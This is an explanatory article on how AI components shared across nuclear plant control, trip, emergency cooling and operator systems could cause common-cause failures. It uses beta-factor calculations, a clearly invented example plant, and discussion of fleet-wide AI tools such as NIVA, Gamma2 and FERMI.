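# Common-cause failures from AI components shared across nuclear control systems

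## Redundant safety systems and common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components or systems from a single cause. Such failures matter in nuclear power because much of a plant's safety comes from redundancy. Several sets of equipment can do the same job, so if some fail, others should still work. A cause that disables every set at once removes that protection. Severe environments and repeated maintenance errors are long-standing examples of such causes. Software errors are a newer one, because separate computers running the same program have the same errors.

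Artificial intelligence (AI) could add another source of common-cause failure. If the systems that run a reactor, shut it down and inform its operators all depend on the same AI model, training data or supporting software, one defect may affect them all. This concern is still about possible designs and has no accident record behind it, since US plants use AI mainly for paperwork and not for reactor control, according to reports from October 2026. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from conventional digital systems, so this analysis starts with how those systems protect a reactor.

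### Four layers of defence

A safety function is a task that keeps the reactor safe. EDF Energy lists three main ones for a reactor protection system: controlling the fuel's reactivity (how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away), removing the fuel's heat, and confining radioactive material.

Four layers of equipment and people serve these functions. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set them out in the form that American reviewers still use:

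- The control system runs the reactor from day to day and keeps it away from unsafe conditions. It is not safety-grade equipment.
- The reactor trip system shuts the reactor down rapidly, chiefly by inserting all the control rods.
- The emergency actuation system starts emergency cooling, relieves pressure, isolates the containment and brings up whatever those tasks need, such as emergency generators.
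- The displays and manual controls let operators see what is happening and act on it.

Each layer backs up the others. When the control system fails, the trip system stops the chain reaction. When both fail, emergency actuation cools the fuel and gives the operators time to reduce reactivity by other means. The operators are the slowest layer but the most flexible, because they can work out a response to an event that no designer foresaw.

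All four layers depend on sensors. If the control system and the trip system read the same faulty sensor, the control system may drive the plant into an unsafe state while the trip system detects no problem and stays idle. Preckshot treated this as a distinct kind of failure, in which one fault both creates the need for protection and blocks it, and wanted designers to ensure that a common sensor failure could disable no more than one layer.

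### Channels and voting

Within a layer, protection comes from duplicate equipment. A channel is a single measurement and decision path, consisting of a sensor, the electronics that read it, and the logic that determines whether to call for action. A division is one of several duplicate sets of this equipment, physically separated from the others. The examples from here on use an invented plant with four divisions, each with its own power supply, room and computer. In each division, one channel measures reactor coolant pressure and votes for a trip when the pressure falls too low. Any two votes trip the reactor.

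Requiring two votes out of four is a compromise between preventing needless shutdowns and ensuring necessary ones. Suppose that at a given moment each channel has one chance in 1,000 of signalling falsely. If a single vote were enough, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about four in 1,000. Requiring two votes cuts this to about six in a million, provided the false signals are independent. Requiring all four would nearly eliminate needless shutdowns, but then one channel that fails to signal could block a necessary shutdown. With a two-out-of-four rule, the reactor can still shut down when two channels fail to signal, and one false signal can't shut it down. Technicians can also take a channel out for testing while the reactor runs.

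*Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*, a study of pressurised water reactors, lists two-out-of-three and two-out-of-four as the usual voting schemes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common layout, "one out of two taken twice", in which four water-level switches form two pairs and a trip needs a signal from at least one switch in each pair.

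### Failures that redundancy covers, and failures that it does not

A random failure is a chance breakdown, such as a worn-out relay, that is unrelated to the state of neighbouring channels. Such failures are likely at some point in a plant's life, so regulators require a safety system to keep working despite any single one and its knock-on effects. Redundancy handles them well. Preckshot recounts that by the late 1970s, work on reactor instruments had led engineers to conclude that, with enough redundancy, the remaining concern was multiple failures that were not random. They regarded physical and electrical separation as only the start of a solution to these.

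Common-cause failure in a digital system usually requires both a latent defect and a trigger. A latent defect is a fault in the design that stays harmless until something sets it off. The trigger can be an unusual plant condition, an external stress, or an untested combination of inputs. In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for reviewers, the NRC warns that latent defects can survive normal design, verification and testing. Nobody can test a digital system completely unless its design is fairly simple. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes both the defect and the trigger in its definition of common-cause failure, in which a single specific event triggers a systematic fault.

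One cause can make several components fail only if the components also share some property. Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call this property the coupling factor and distinguish it from the root cause. Coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or room. Components that share a coupling factor form a common-cause group. A designer can address the root cause by improving the software, or the coupling factor by using different software in different divisions.

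Older analogue equipment was also subject to common-cause failures, but engineers could usually assume that the causes, such as corrosion or wear, acted slowly. Inspectors therefore had a chance to find the first failed channel before the fourth failed. A software defect gives no such warning, because four identical programs can run correctly for years and then fail together when the same condition reaches all of them.

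A shutdown at Columbia Generating Station, which the plant reported in 2009, shows latent defects and a trigger at work in conventional software. The NRC, in *Distributed Control Systems*, a training chapter, gives the sequence. An electrical fault cut the generator off from its load, and the turbine and reactor tripped. Two digital control systems then failed to do their jobs:

- The turbine control software classified a genuine spike in reactor pressure as an invalid signal. It switched to manual mode and locked the bypass valves, which carry steam past the turbine, fully open. The operators did not recognise the failure, and the reactor cooled by 106°F (59°C) in about six and a half minutes.
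- The feedwater software tried to speed up the feedwater pumps so sharply that the pressure at their inlets fell below its limit. The pumps shut down, the reactor lost its feedwater flow, and operators had to use safety systems to control the water level.

Engineers had introduced both errors when they modified the two systems, and this transient was the first event to expose them. The errors were separate and shared only a trigger, so Columbia is not a pure case of one defect in several copies. But the plant had fast-tracked both modifications, and its staff had looked for design problems in both on a simulator that lacked some features of the new equipment.

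The same NRC chapter summarises a review by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, of more than 300 reports of digital-system events over twenty years. Despite the example of Columbia, software did not stand out as a dominant contributor to actual or potential common-cause failures. Errors in the plants' own processes, such as a wrongly calculated setpoint or a badly executed maintenance procedure, were more prevalent. A technician who enters the same wrong number in all four channels can defeat them all, just as a programming mistake can.

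Common-cause failures are also rare, and apparently becoming rarer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, count 164 events at US plants in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about 3. Complete common-cause failures fell from 25 to 2. These figures come mostly from failures of pumps, valves, generators and other hardware, so they are weak evidence about software and no evidence about AI.

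#### Two effects

A common-cause failure can do harm in two ways. It can disable a safety function, so that no channel votes for a trip when the example plant's pressure falls. It can also cause a spurious actuation, in which a safety or control function operates when it isn't needed.

The loss of a function tends to stay hidden until the plant needs that function, and the danger is that an accident will happen before anyone finds and repairs the fault. A spurious actuation is apparent at once because it is itself an event, such as a reactor trip or the opening of a valve that should have stayed shut. The NRC therefore has analysts combine a loss of function with normal operation or with another event, such as an accident, but treat a spurious actuation as an initiating event.

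One defect can both prevent a needed safety action and trigger an unneeded one. If all four channels of the example plant read pressure too high, they will miss a real fall in pressure and may also open a relief valve when pressure has not risen. Voting does not filter out either error because the channels agree.

#### Cascades

In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause, whereas in a cascade each failure causes the next. For example, the computers in all four divisions could crash because they run the same program and receive the same pressure value, without any crash causing another. It would be a cascade if one division's computer sent corrupted data to a second, which crashed and sent corrupted data to a third.

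Definitions of common-cause failure differ on whether to include cascades. Rausand and Lundteigen observe that no definition is generally accepted, and the one they find most comprehensive, by Smith and Watson in 1980, excludes cascades. Preckshot includes these consequential failures. The narrower definition is more useful for shared AI because cascades and shared mistakes need different remedies. Isolating the four computers from one another stops a cascade but does not prevent all four from making the same mistake.

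### The beta-factor model

How much protection does a common cause take away? The simplest way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Let p be the probability that a channel fails to respond when the plant needs it. The model splits p into two parts:

p = (1 − β)p + βp

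The first part covers failures of that channel alone, and the second, βp, covers failures from causes that affect all the channels together. So β (beta) is the fraction of a channel's failures that it shares with the rest of its group, or equivalently, the probability that a given channel failure is a common-cause failure.

Take the example plant with p = 0.001. Any two channels can trip the reactor, so the trip fails only if at least three of the four fail. If failures are independent, there are four ways for exactly three channels to fail and one way for all four:

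4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

That is about four in a billion. Now let β be 0.05, so that one failure in twenty is shared. The shared part alone defeats the trip with probability

βp = 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or 5 in 100,000. This is some 12,500 times the independent figure, which no longer matters to the answer.

A different voting rule would not help. Rausand and Lundteigen work through one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three systems and find the same shared term in both, because the model assumes that a common cause takes out every channel. The same arithmetic extends to four channels:

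| Votes needed for a trip | Trip defeated by independent failures | Trip defeated by the shared part (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 of 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 of 4 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a fifth or sixth channel would further reduce the values in the middle column but not those in the right-hand column, which fall only if p or β is lower.

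Analysts estimate β from failure data, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about matters such as separation, diversity and training. It yields values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the action. An older checklist by Humphreys, from 1987, gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. Critics of the IEC checklist say its scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained, and it seems fair to treat any particular β as a rough guess. The table's argument holds even at β = 0.005, the bottom of the IEC range, where the shared part is 5 in a million, over a thousand times the independent figure for two out of four.

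Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, applied the method to conventional software in a four-division digital trip system. For the processors that compare measurements with trip limits, they estimated an individual software failure probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and a probability of shared failure across all divisions of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 5% of the total. These modelled values rest on assumptions about human error during software development, not on observed failures.

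They found a failure probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the trip system as a whole. Mechanical failure of the control rods was the main contributor, and shared software failures had no significant role. This total is lower than their figure for the shared processor failure, which suggests that the modelled system could trip the reactor some other way. A high probability of shared failure in one set of components is dangerous only if nothing else can perform their function.

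The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a failure affects either one channel or all of them, never a number in between. Most plant risk studies now use more detailed models that allow for partial failures. But the simpler assumption may describe identical software quite well.

### What an AI component is

An AI component is a part that learned its behaviour from data, together with the software that prepares its inputs and runs it. The definition includes this software because a mistake in it, such as a wrong unit conversion, corrupts the answer just as a badly trained model would. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes the usual procedure. Developers train a system on data until it gives the desired output, then test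 it on independent data to see whether it performs as expected.

Conventional control software follows written rules, such as voting for a trip if pressure falls below a set value. An engineer can read the rule, compare it with the specification and trace a wrong output to the line that produced it. The regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise such logic and readily notice when a circuit misbehaves. The behaviour of a neural network, a common type of AI model, depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to the pressure rule.

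This changes what a latent defect looks like. The defects at Columbia were design errors in written software, so engineers could hope to find the faulty logic and correct it. Each channel of the example plant might instead contain a model that estimates how close the coolant is to boiling from its pressure, temperature and flow. The model could be accurate under almost all conditions but overestimate the margin to boiling for one combination of low flow and falling pressure. Even if every line of code were correct, the model would fail whenever the plant entered that range of conditions, and no document would record the range's limits.

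A deterministic model always produces the same output from the same input. If all four channels run copies of one such model and receive the same input, an error in one copy occurs in all of them, so β is 1 for the model's own errors. Redundancy still protects against a broken sensor or a dead power supply, but it gives no protection against the model's errors.

This value follows from the definition of β rather than from measurement, and real channels would not quite meet its assumptions. Each channel has its own sensor, and the readings differ slightly. Near the edge of the bad region, one copy's reading may fall inside and another's outside, so β approaches 1 without reaching it. Deep inside the region, the differences would be too small to put any copy's reading outside it.

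The effect on the example plant is large even if model errors are only part of the problem. Suppose half of each channel's p = 0.001 comes from hardware with β = 0.05, and half from model errors with β = 1. The shared part becomes

(0.0005 × 0.05) + (0.0005 × 1) = 0.000525

or about 5 in 10,000. This is ten times the earlier figure. A single channel would fail with probability 0.001, so the whole four-channel arrangement has improved matters by less than a factor of two. (The even split is invented. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.)

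The same reasoning applies to conventional software, and the NRC lists identical copies of software in redundant divisions among the conditions that make a system vulnerable to common-cause failure. With AI, the defect is harder to find beforehand. The regulators doubt that existing verification methods can quantify all the errors in an AI system, and think that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of its safety.

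The calculation also covers only copies within one system, but an AI component shared by several systems could cause failures in more than one of them. Ma and colleagues distinguish failures within the redundant trains of a digital system from digital failures that affect several systems with different functions. For failures across systems, they argue that analysts should write the dependencies explicitly into the plant's risk model instead of using a β-style fraction. The regulators note that common-cause failure also remains possible where several reactor facilities use the same AI system.

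Everything above assumes a frozen model, one whose developers fix its behaviour before use. Its copies stay identical until someone replaces them, which keeps β high but means that the plant runs the model that the engineers tested. Other models keep learning from new data while in service. If four copies each learned from their own division's readings, they would drift apart, and β might fall somewhat. However, the regulators warn that an earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete once a system changes its behaviour in response to feedback. If all four copies instead learned from one common stream of plant data, they could change together, and a fault in that stream would reach every division.

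## Where several safety functions can come to depend on one AI component

Nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors had the chance to adopt AI tools in 2026, and most did, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Two of the main suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, provide language models that search large collections of records to help staff file paperwork faster or find out how similar problems were solved before. The magazine stressed that people oversee both companies' models and that the models are kept well away from plant operations.

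On this evidence, no US reactor has several safety functions that depend on one AI component. They could depend on one directly if plant systems contained the same component or acted on its output, but so far such arrangements exist only in proposals and research. Indirect dependence is already possible, because engineers at many plants now use the same AI tools when they work on systems that contain no AI.

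### Proposed uses in control

Some officials want AI to go much further. At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, described software that would interpret plant data in real time, detect small deviations early and recommend action. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that one of his slides described a future with less than 5% human intervention during normal operations. This is an aspiration rather than a design, and not all suppliers expect it to happen. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the supplier Atomic Canyon, does not think AI will make decisions about plant operations in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the same IEEE Spectrum report.

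Researchers have made some progress towards using AI for control. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, includes a case study of the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC). It applies NAMAC to EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994. A digital twin, a computer model that tracks the state of a plant, predicts the temperature at the centre of the fuel during a loss of coolant flow. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a fault-diagnosis tool, PRO-AID, with a language model that explains the diagnosis to operators in plain terms, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

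Both projects put a learned model between the sensors and the people or systems that act on their readings. A plant that adopted such a model would have reason to use it in several places, because a good estimate of fuel temperature is useful to the control system, the protection systems and the operators.

### A shared estimate in the example plant

Take the example plant, which is invented, as are all the temperatures below. Each of its four divisions now runs a copy of one trained network that estimates fuel temperature. A power reactor has no practical way to measure the temperature inside its fuel during operation, so the plant has to infer it. The network does so from three things that sensors can measure: coolant temperature, coolant flow and neutron flux (the intensity of neutrons in the core, which indicates power). The estimates then go to four places:

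- Power control moves the control rods to hold the fuel at 1,200°C.
- The reactor trip system shuts the reactor down if two divisions estimate more than 1,400°C.
- The emergency actuation system starts emergency cooling if two divisions estimate more than 1,450°C.
- The operator display shows the average of the four estimates.

Suppose the network underestimates fuel temperature by 300°C when flow is slightly reduced and flux is high. If the plant enters that condition, the control system responds to the low estimate by raising power until the estimate returns to 1,200°C. The fuel is then at 1,500°C, which is above both protection limits. No division votes for a trip or for emergency cooling, because all four networks report 1,200°C, and the display shows the operators a normal reading.

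The plant nominally has four layers of defence, but none of them protects against this condition automatically, and the control layer causes the overheating that the other layers are meant to stop. The trip on low coolant pressure still works, but it does not activate because extra power tends to raise the pressure. The operators might notice that the raw flux looks too high for the displayed temperature, but they would have to distrust the display to act on it.

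If the network instead read 300°C too high, fuel at a normal 1,200°C would appear to be at 1,500°C, causing a spurious trip and spurious emergency cooling.

Sharing a component across layers can make them much more likely to fail together, even if the component is rarely wrong. Suppose that the trip system and the emergency actuation system each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 100 million demands. If a tenth of each system's failures came from the shared estimate, both would fail about once in 100,000 demands, or a thousand times as often.

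### Routes of sharing

The example plant shares its network in two ways at once, and it could share in several others that are harder to see.

Safety functions can most simply come to depend on one AI component through copied weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who has trained and tested one network can install the same weights file in all four divisions. This is cheap and leaves engineers only one network to assess, but it puts identical errors in every division. Different systems can also share weights, for example if the trip system and the emergency actuation system have separate computers but load the same file.

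A plant can also send one estimate to several functions. Designers might well prefer this, because a control system and a display that disagree about fuel temperature would confuse the operators. Sharing an estimate has a different effect from copying weights. If each division ran a different network but still sent its estimate to all four functions, three good networks could outvote a bad one, and the protection systems would probably still work. If every function in a division had its own copy of the network, the wiring would look more independent, but all the copies would make the same mistake.

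Products from different suppliers can contain the same pretrained model. Developers often start with a model someone else trained and adjust it on their own data, so two products with different names may get most of their weights from the same source. The adjustment may or may not remove an inherited defect. This kind of sharing could happen in nuclear document search. Atomic Canyon's FERMI models are open source, and Power Magazine lists the US national laboratories, independent researchers and nuclear institutions among those who may use the technology. Any of them could build a product on it. A model for fuel temperature might spread in the same way, though no source describes one that has.

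Networks that developers train separately can still share training data. This matters especially for reactors, because real plants have produced very little data on accidents and networks have to learn about them largely from simulators. If a simulator exaggerates how well the coolant removes heat at low flow, every network that learns from it will tend to underestimate fuel temperature in those conditions, and tests that use the same simulator will miss the error. The document tools also have overlapping sources. FERMI learned from more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that Nuclearn's Gamma2 model learned from over four terabytes of data from bodies such as the NRC and the IAEA. Although the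 two products are separate, both depend on what the NRC has published.

Conventional programs can share errors even when they are developed separately. Shorthill and colleagues report that in 1990 four mathematical programs (MACSYMA, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce) all gave the same incorrect results, although different companies had written them in different programming languages.

Much of an AI component is ordinary software, which several systems can share even when their neural networks differ. Before a network receives a reading, other code converts its units, filters out noise and rejects values that look impossible. If a shared filter rejected a real pressure spike, as Columbia's turbine software did, it would hide the spike from four different networks behind it. The filtered reading then goes to the runtime, the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, which relies on an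 operating system and a processor. Shorthill and colleagues list communication software, software platforms and operating systems among the support programs that could make several systems fail together. Their earlier study of conventional digital protection also found a shared hardware dependency, because the reactor trip and emergency actuation functions used processors in the same rack.

Finally, one supplier can serve many plants, so a defect can affect sites beyond the one where it first appears. Nuclearn claims more than 65 US partners, and its Gamma2 model is in use in the United States, Canada and Britain. Monitoring tools may spread in the same way. Verdantix, a consultancy, describes a tool that detected miscalibrated sensors at Constellation Energy's Limerick plant, and says Constellation is now extending it across its fleet. None of these products controls a reactor. But if a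 supplier sold the example plant's network to ten sites, a defect in it could affect forty divisions. Trouble-free operation at nine sites would also be little evidence that the tenth would run without trouble, unless the nine had met the conditions that trigger the defect.

### Four types of software common-cause failure

A way of sorting these routes is to ask where the defect is and what connects it to the systems that fail. Shorthill and colleagues use a scheme with four types, which concerns conventional digital controllers:

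- In type 1, the defect is in a controller that two or more systems share.
- In type 2, it is in an outside resource on which a shared controller depends.
- In type 3, the systems have separate controllers, but these all use one resource, and the defect is there.
- In type 4, each controller contains the same defect or a similar one.

The scheme links each type to coupling factors. A common input can lead to type 2 or type 3, and a common software design can lead to type 1 or type 4. Common functional requirements, which specify what the software must do, can lead to type 4 even if two teams implement them differently.

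Applying the scheme to AI takes some interpretation. The example plant's single estimate could fall under any of the first three types, depending on the hardware. If one computer runs the network, the trip logic and the emergency actuation logic, the failure is type 1. If that computer receives the estimate from a network elsewhere, it is type 2. If the trip and the emergency actuation have separate computers that read the same estimate, it is type 3. The other routes fit as follows:

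| Route | Example of the defect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The same network error in all four divisions | 4 |
| One estimate sent to several functions | One wrong temperature that several functions act on | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Common pretrained model | One inherited error in two suppliers' networks | 4 |
| Common training data or simulator | One simulator error that separate networks have learned | 4 |
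| Common input processing or runtime software | The same faulty filter in every division | 4, or 3 if one filter serves them all |
| Common processor | A fault in a computer that runs both trip and emergency actuation | 1 |
| One supplier serving many plants | The same error at ten sites | 4, or 3 if all sites use one online service |

Most of the ways machine learning can create a shared dependence fall under type 4. The first three types are visible in a drawing of the plant's systems, which will show one box with several lines running from it. In type 4, the controllers that fail together need not be connected. For example, two neural networks trained on the same simulator can run in different buildings, on different processors, with no cable between them.

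### One AI tool behind separate systems

Safety functions can also come to depend on one AI component indirectly, through common requirements. Two systems may have different designs, different suppliers and no AI inside, yet the engineers who specified, programmed, tested or maintained them may all have consulted the same AI tool. An error in the tool's answer then becomes an ordinary error in both conventional systems.

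The tool with the widest reach is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that NIVA was available across the North American fleet, to plants that belong to three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' own safety organisation; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the three groups chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive process. INPO sponsors the project and EPRI manages it.

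NIVA launched with two assistants. One answers questions from NRC guides, industry guidance and technical reports. The other searches operating experience, the industry's records of what has gone wrong at its plants. Both work by retrieval, finding relevant documents and then writing an answer from them with citations. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was due for a pilot late in 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides, describes the third assistant's purpose as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. It would still only advise people, but on what to do with equipment, some of which could belong to safety systems.

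A shared search tool can cause harm by omitting relevant reports. Suppose a valve fails at one plant in an unusual way and the staff describe it in unusual words. If the search model ranks their report too low, engineers at dozens of other plants could search for information about that valve and never see the report. If the plants used separate search tools, or their staff read the reports themselves, some would probably find it and warn the rest. But keyword searches also miss reports, and a better search tool could expose common defects that plants now overlook. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

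Engineers working on new reactors and existing plants are also adopting AI tools. Southern Nuclear uses Microsoft's Copilot agents in engineering and licensing, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has adopted Nuclearn's platform for its engineering staff, as Cascade Business News' *NuScale Power Deploys Nuclear-Specific AI from NPX & Nuclearn to Speed Development* reports. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, told reporters in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). Nuclearn, a vendor, claims that the document tool Gamma2 solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Such pumps supply cooling water when the main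 supply fails. If so, the tool influenced safety equipment through the people who used it. Shorthill and colleagues have also tried using language models to analyze shared dependencies.

Suppose the example plant buys a backup trip system from a second supplier. The backup runs on different processors and contains no AI. Both suppliers' engineers ask the same assistant for the lowest coolant flow at which the reactor may keep running. The right answer is 90% of normal flow, but the assistant finds an analysis for an older type of fuel and answers 80%. Both teams write 80% into their requirements, so the two systems have the same wrong limit even though their code is different. If the test engineers ask the same assistant what result to expect, both systems will also pass their tests.

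The resulting defect is an ordinary process error of the kind that stood out in EPRI's review of digital-system events. An AI assistant adds a way for teams that never speak to each other to end up with the same wrong setpoint.

Several safety functions can also come to depend on one AI component through maintenance. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine is not a safety system, but if it then trips more often, the reactor does too, and the safety systems face more demands. The regulators' example covers only the turbine. If the same tool also recommended less maintenance on the emergency cooling pumps, the effects would multiply. With twice as many demands and pumps twice as likely to fail, the plant would need cooling and not get it four times as often.

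### Output that people can check

The obvious argument for these tools is that people can check their output, and the 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gives this considerable weight. The paper classifies AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how autonomously the AI operates. Where failure could seriously affect safety, it distinguishes systems whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from systems that leave too little time for this. Tools that help design or maintain safety systems are in the first group. Control and protection algorithms are in the second, where the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage. The example plant's network would also be in the second group, since nobody can verify a fuel temperature in the seconds before a trip.

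The regulators warn that even when a tool's output can be checked, an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety, and they want a robust verification process for any output. In the same passage, they warn about common-cause failure in AI shared by several reactor facilities. This warning closely fits a fleet-wide assistant if engineers use it for work on safety systems, although the paper predates NIVA's launch by two years and does not mention it.

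In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) are doubtful about how well people will check licensing documents written by language models. Sofia Guerra is a nuclear safety specialist and Heidy Khlaaf is the institute's chief AI scientist, and both support nuclear energy, according to the institute. They argue that licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that writing the documents helps them understand those risks. A model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors, omissions and misreadings of safety standards. Reviewers may miss these because of automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over other sources. Guerra and Khlaaf think a review careful enough to overcome this bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

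Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude scored below 50% on short factual questions, and a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Neither result is much evidence about a tool in late 2026 that looks up documents before it answers. Their argument about automation bias holds up better because it concerns people. It may get stronger as the tools improve, since a reviewer who has found no mistake in a hundred drafts has little reason to look hard at the next one. They also object that nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model, although nuclear work requires such records. Without them, a plant's operator cannot tell whether two models have a common origin and might therefore share defects.

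Developers and users reply that experts review the output. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI might get a user 70–90% of the way, but the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said staff are always validating and looking at outputs when the agency uses AI.

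The best published support for this reply is an Energy Department trial of Gordian, an AI tool from the start-up Everstar. Gordian turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day instead of the usual four to six weeks. A human specialist then checked the document and found that it met professional standards, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*. The tool had also flagged places where it lacked information. This is encouraging, but it is one document, and reformatting an existing analysis is easier than deciding what the analysis should contain. The trial also could not show how often a reviewer misses an error, because measuring that requires knowing where the errors were.

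Citations like NIVA's should make wrong statements easier to catch, since a reviewer can check them against the source. They help less with omissions, and not at all if the source is out of date and the reviewer does not know it.

Even good reviewers protect separate systems less well when the drafts come from one tool. Suppose that each reviewer catches nine wrong limits out of ten. If two teams work out the flow limit separately, the same wrong number can reach both trip systems only if both teams make the same mistake and both reviewers miss it. If both teams take the number from one assistant, a single error by the assistant gives both reviewers the same wrong number. If the reviewers erred independently, both would miss it one time in a hundred. But they are looking at the same number with the same plausible citation, and whatever persuades one will probably persuade the other, so the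 chance that both miss it could be close to one in ten.

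## How unfamiliar plant conditions make every copy wrong together

A shared model does harm only when it is wrong. Trained models tend to do well in conditions like those in their training data and badly in conditions far from them. An accident moves a plant towards unfamiliar conditions, so four copies of one model can all go wrong at the same time, when the plant needs them.

### A loss of flow in the example plant

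Suppose the developers of the example plant's fuel-temperature network trained it on simulated transients in which coolant flow never fell below 60% of normal. Two coolant pumps then lose power, and flow drops well below that level. Real pressurised water reactors also trip on low flow, but the example plant has no such trip, which makes the network's effect easier to follow. Each division has its own sensors, and their flow readings differ by less than 1%. All the numbers are invented.

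| Time (seconds) | Coolant flow | True fuel temperature | The four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,200°C | 1,198–1,202°C |
| 10 | 80% | 1,260°C | 1,257–1,262°C |
| 20 | 60% | 1,340°C | 1,336–1,343°C |
| 30 | 45% | 1,430°C | 1,346–1,349°C |
| 40 | 35% | 1,520°C | 1,348–1,351°C |

The estimates are good down to 60% flow. Below that, the network has no data. Some networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond their data, but this one levels off at about 1,350°C. After 40 seconds the estimate is 170°C too low, but nothing about it looks wrong. Fuel can have that temperature, the value changes smoothly, and the four divisions agree to within a few degrees. They agree more closely than at 60% flow because the network has almost stopped responding to flow, so small differences between the flow readings barely affect the estimates.

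The vote accepts the shared error, and each function that uses the estimate goes wrong in its own way:

- The reactor does not trip. Correct estimates would have tripped it after about 27 seconds.
- Emergency cooling starts late. Had the trip failed for some other reason, correct estimates would have started the cooling after about 32 seconds. Now the operators have to start it by hand, and if they take five minutes, it is about four and a half minutes late.
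- The display shows a temperature that rose and then steadied, as if the transient had ended by itself. This could easily be why the operators take five minutes.
- Power control inserts the control rods too gently. It responds to an apparent excess of 150°C over its target when the real excess is 320°C.

Unfamiliar conditions can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the plant restarts with unusually cold coolant, a condition the developers never simulated, and all four copies estimate the fuel temperature at 1,480°C when it is 700°C. The reactor trips and emergency cooling starts, although neither is needed, and the display gives the operators a reason to leave the cooling running.

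### Why accidents have the least data

A reactor that runs for a year produces about 31.5 million seconds of readings, nearly all of them taken close to full power. If the year includes one 40-second loss of flow, that transient makes up about one part in 800,000 of the record. Training usually adjusts a network to reduce its average error, so a network could get the whole transient wrong while barely raising that average. Most plants have no severe accident in their records, and nobody can cause one to collect data.

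Simulators fill only part of the gap, because accidents can unfold in so many ways. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) used 11,000 simulated accidents at a Korean reactor design, the OPR1000. Ten of their model's inputs record whether a pump, heat exchanger or emergency measure is on or off, which allows 1,024 combinations even without varying the timing. Yet all 11,000 runs were versions of one accident, a total loss of the water that cools the plant's components. Jeong and colleagues state that the model's performance on other accidents, such as a loss of coolant or a station blackout, is unknown.

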